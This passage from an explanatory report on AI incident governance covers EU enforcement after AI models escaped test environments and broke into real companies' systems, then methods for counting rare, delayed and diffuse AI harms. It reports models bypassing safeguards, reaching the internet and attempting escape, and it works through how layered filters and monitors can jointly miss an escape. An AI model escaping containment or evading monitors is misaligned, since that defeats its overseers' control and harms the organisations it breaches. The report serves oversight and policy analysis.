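Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. The EU is nevertheless ahead of most governments. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

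### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had much stronger powers over AI developers than Californian officials have. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving incomplete information.

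The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if these fail, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that by October the office had used those powers to request information from developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

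OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Google disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had also entered the systems of three real companies during a test, but the reports of planned investigations do not name Google.

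On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had asked for information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

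The companies' best defence is that the Act may not cover models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released. Read literally, the exclusion would put this model entirely outside the Act.

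The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until they retire it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code supports this reading, because signatories promise to stop developing a model, and not to sell it, if its risks are unacceptable. But the code is voluntary, and breaking a promise in it does not automatically breach the Act.

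Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission's argument seems strong for a model that a developer tests and later sells, because testing is part of the model's life cycle, but it is weaker for a model that the developer never meant to sell. If a court accepted the exemption for such models, a company could keep its most dangerous model for its own use without having to report on it to the AI Office under Article 55, even if the model attacked other companies.

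Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's powers are badly suited to these cases. Ordering a company to withdraw a model achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify what they can demand, such as cutting a developer's models off from the internet until the developer fixes the safety problems. That would be closer to HSE's power to stop dangerous work on a building site.

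If the Commission fines either company, the company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. The court could then settle whether the exemption covers testing, but a ruling would probably take several years.

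## Counting harm that is rare, delayed or spread across many people

The EU and California will eventually want to know whether their AI rules prevent harm. Some AI harms, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, are as easy to count as falls on a building site. But several of the harms that worry legislators most are harder to count because they are rare, take years to appear, or affect each victim only slightly.

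### Three kinds of harm

The rare harms are those that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people with a biological weapon a model helped make. Everyone would notice such an event, but a regulator might go decades without seeing one.

Children's dependence on AI systems is a delayed harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 reported incidents involving children, lists it among the harms that build up slowly and rarely produce a reportable event. The cause is also uncertain, because a teenager who spends three hours a day with an AI companion and has few friends at 20 may have been lonely to begin with.

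Other harm is small for each person but spread across many people. The AI Incident Database's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) includes an allegation that Kalibrate's pricing software helped California petrol stations coordinate higher prices. Suppose, for illustration, that such software added five cents a gallon. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would lose $25 a year and probably never notice, but ten million such drivers would together lose $250 million a year.

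| | Fall from a roof | AI catastrophe | Child's dependence on a chatbot | Coordinated fuel prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim? | Yes | Yes, many | Sometimes, years later | No, almost every driver loses a little |
| Single moment? | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Known exposure? | Yes, hours worked | No agreed measure | Only the company knows the hours of use | Fuel sales, but not the share the software affected |
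| One responsible party? | Usually the employer | Perhaps a developer, a user and an attacker | Perhaps several apps | A software company and many stations |
| Record of harm kept by someone else? | Yes, including a death certificate | Yes, though perhaps not of AI's part in it | Rarely | Pump prices, but not what they would have been |

Of the three harms, an AI catastrophe is the most like a fall from a roof. It is hard to measure because there are too few events to count, whereas dependence and overcharging are hard to measure because cases go unrecorded.

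Even with records, anyone counting harm from AI would have to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask how to count harm from one model that reaches many people, and whether a failure that recurs is one incident or several. The AI Incident Database gives a single incident number to a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, and another to a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

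Official forms suit sudden accidents better than harm that develops slowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template asks for the dates when an incident started, ended and came to light, without defining any of them. Nobody could give a start date for a child's dependence on a chatbot. The template also concentrates on harm to users, so it could miss drivers who overpay for fuel because of pricing software that they don't use themselves.

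### No death certificate for AI harm

The American count of construction deaths relies partly on death certificates, which a doctor or coroner completes whether or not the employer cooperates. The standard certificate has a field for whether an injury happened at work.

The death certificate form has no question about AI. If a man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, official statistics will count his death as a suicide. The chatbot's possible part in it may come to light only if his family reads the messages and tells a lawyer or a reporter. Harm short of death is usually documented even less, since no official issues a certificate when, for example, a hiring program wrongly rejects someone.

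*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that there is rarely a single authoritative source of data on AI harm. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the records are missing because companies fear lawsuits over what they write down and governments have no tradition of tracking the harm that software does. Collecting data that could make powerful companies liable is also politically difficult, he adds. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which they already have procedures and broad support. That is a practical place to start and would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not dependence or overcharging.

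### What a small count can prove

Even a perfect count changes by chance. If building sites are equally dangerous two years running, the number of deaths will still differ. Statisticians usually treat counts of independent accidents as following a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) is the square root of the expected count. To compare two years with counts $N_1$ and $N_2$, they divide the change by the standard deviation of the difference:

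$$z = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{\sqrt{N_1 + N_2}}$$

| | Deaths | Fall | Standard deviation of the difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 to 2024 | 1,075 to 1,034 | 41 | about 46 | 0.9 |
| Great Britain, 2024/25 to 2025/26 | 35 to 25 | 10 | about 8 | 1.3 |

Researchers usually want a z of about 2 before they rule out chance. If the danger had not changed, chance would produce a difference as large as the American one nearly 40% of the time, and one as large as the British one about a quarter of the time. So neither decline shows that building sites became safer.

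American deaths would have had to fall by about 90 in a year, or 8%, to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and British deaths by about 15, or more than 40%. The real thresholds are a little higher, because accidents that kill several people at once make the counts more variable. The British fall from 51 to 25 over two years does pass, with a z of 3, but 51 was an unusually bad year, so starting from it exaggerates the improvement.

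For AI catastrophes the count may be zero, which is even harder to interpret. Suppose five developers each go two years without one, making ten developer-years. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ a year for each developer, the probability of such a quiet record is $e^{-10\lambda}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-10\lambda} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{10} \approx 0.3$$

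Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the time observed. Here the bound is consistent with each developer causing a catastrophe every three years or so, or the five together causing three every two years. Nobody thinks the real rate is that high, but two years without a catastrophe are not enough to rule it out. Ten developers with ten such years each would lower the bound to 0.03 catastrophes per developer per year, which is still about one every three years across the industry. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same, but a record without catastrophes for today's models is little evidence about the models of 2036.

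A law's effect on catastrophes would be very hard to detect for years. If ten developers would together cause an average of one catastrophe every five years, and a new law halved that rate, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would rise from 37% to 61%. Such a quiet period would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked, as the quiet period on British oil platforms after Piper Alpha was. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the law had failed, since the chance of at least one in five years would still be 39%.

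Regulators of self-driving cars have the same problem, even though their data is far better. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe accidents. An early study of Waymo's robotaxis covered 7.14 million miles. Human drivers in the US cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the study's data on crashes in general was much more informative than its data on deaths.

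Catastrophes are too rare to show whether an AI law aimed at preventing them works, so researchers need to measure something that happens more often. When harm is delayed, they can measure exposure instead, as they did with silica dust, but no one has yet established how many hours of chatbot use are harmful.

### Whether near misses predict disasters

Where harm is rare, near misses are the obvious thing to count instead, and AI companies have many. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken troubling steps, such as bypassing safeguards or leaving a test environment. Most had caused no known harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

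The idea that near misses predict disasters comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the number of small accidents would also reduce deaths.

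Critics dispute the numbers and the conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. Serious accidents can also have different causes from minor ones, just as fires on an oil platform have different causes from falls. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions.

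A weaker version of the triangle has some support. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found in 2018 that sites with more of the less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death. American states with few reported construction injuries and many deaths seem to contradict this, but employers there may just report fewer of their injuries. A small accident is probably a warning of a large one when both have the same cause.

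Heinrich's ratio does not transfer to AI. Applied to 20,000 incidents, it would give about 67 major injuries, whereas the incidents Mills describes involve such things as hacked websites and leaked images. But some control near misses, in the sense the US agencies use, share a cause with something worse. In May 2026, agents found a way onto the internet, an early stage of the same failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July. A lawyer's invented citations, by contrast, are not evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

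Near misses are most useful for measuring how often each safeguard fails. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 100, the network filter misses one attempt in 100, and the monitoring software misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in a million runs:

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

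A company that does a million runs a year should then expect about one. But if everything that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the company should expect 100. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is a poor assumption when agents share methods, as OpenAI's did, so engineers would have to test the safeguards together as well as separately.

The total number of near misses is a bad way to compare companies, because a company could halve its count by testing half as much. Mills says companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage becomes a large count. The percentage can also be misleading. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of certain test runs, but the model could not finish the task in those tests without escaping, so the figure would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

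### Dividing by the amount of use

A rate avoids that problem, provided somebody knows how much people use the system. As with employers' accident reports, the number of recorded incidents depends on the share that people report, but it also grows with use:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots to seek support about suicide or self-harm. They separately estimated in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

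| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the rate of harmful conversations fell, but the total number rose by two thirds. The rate is a better measure of whether the chatbots improved, but a health service needs the total to plan for the consequences.

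The figures are rough. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also disclosed how often its models gave undesirable answers in a set of difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied both rates to every major chatbot in the United States. Their estimates of total harm may be too high, because ordinary conversations are probably easier to handle than the difficult ones. The method may also hide worse results on companion apps, which are popular with teenagers. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

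Public figures on use are scarce, so researchers sometimes resort to odd substitutes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sensibly uses miles driven for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes it uses the number of stars that programmers have given the relevant software on the website GitHub. Programmers use stars to bookmark software they like, so the count doesn't measure how many fake videos people made with it.

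For AI agents, the closest equivalent of hours worked might be the agent-hour, or one copy of a model working for one hour. But a fast model can do more in an hour than a slow one, so a company could lower its rate per agent-hour by running its agents more slowly. A rate per 1,000 tasks in which the agent had internet access would be fairer because it would count chances to do harm instead of time.

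To turn a count of harms into a rate, the count has to be divided by a measure of use, and the AI company would supply that measure itself. Lin and colleagues accept that a proper evaluation often needs the operator's help because nobody else knows how much people use its system, but they want the operator to disclose its methods and let others repeat the analysis where possible. In construction, the Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this conflict of interest by taking the denominator from a household survey.

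### What the public databases contain

By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards that month.

The tenfold difference comes mostly from how the two databases collect entries and what they count, not from how dangerous AI is. Editors review what people submit to the AI Incident Database, whereas the OECD uses software to search a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD also includes events that might lead to harm. Its entries for November 10 include Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data centre parts, and a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years.

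Both collections depend heavily on the news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that this favours novel and emotional stories over technical failures in which nobody dies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that the media probably cover only a small subset of cases.

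Trends in the databases are no more reliable than totals. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD finds that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure shows whether the average AI system has become more dangerous, because use and media attention both changed.

One editor's choice of where to search can also change the pattern of recorded incidents. Atherton added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. At least 15 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because he had searched its local news for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm happens.

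These collections can reveal unfamiliar kinds of harm and establish a minimum number of cases, but that minimum can be far below the true number. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were millions of harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, but found only two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Most harmful responses never lead to anything a journalist would report.

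Readers also learn little from counts about which precautions work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that companies seldom report when a safeguard worked. Diffuse harm is even harder to find. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which its AI Incident Tracker uses to rate the severity of each case, does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

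### Logs, complaints and surveys

An audit of a company's logs can reveal events that no journalist hears about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep records of what their agents did and make them available to investigators. It argues that public databases usually lack details, such as the agent's written reasoning, that investigators need to find the cause of an incident.

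Reading a random sample of transcripts finds common failures but usually misses rare ones. If an auditor reads 1,000 transcripts and finds no breach, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the breach rate, which would allow 3,000 breaches in a million transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would have had about a 2% chance of including any of its three incidents. An auditor looking for rare events therefore has to rely mainly on software that flags suspicious transcripts, and read a random sample of the rest to see what the software misses.

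Logs also end where the conversation does. They show that a chatbot gave a teenager bad advice, but not whether the teenager followed it.

Reports from users can fill some of that gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They argue that some diffuse harm can be detected only through the people it affects. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes a similar system in American medicine, where drug manufacturers must report side effects and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. The paper recommends the same mixture for AI, with compulsory reports limited at first to severe events, but warns that voluntary systems tend to miss many cases.

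A complaint system only works for people who know they have a complaint. The driver who loses $25 a year will not fill in a form, and a child who depends on a chatbot may not see this as a problem. All 1,331 cases in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit.

Surveys and price comparisons would reveal more about these two harms than any reporting duty. Researchers could interview the same children every year about their use of chatbots, their sleep and their friendships, starting before most of them begin using one. This would take several years, and children who choose to use chatbots heavily may differ from the others in ways the interviews miss. Measuring the fuel overcharge could be quicker and would require no incident reports. Economists could compare prices at stations before and after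 they adopted the software with prices at similar stations that never did. If competitors raised their own prices in response, the comparison would underestimate the harm.
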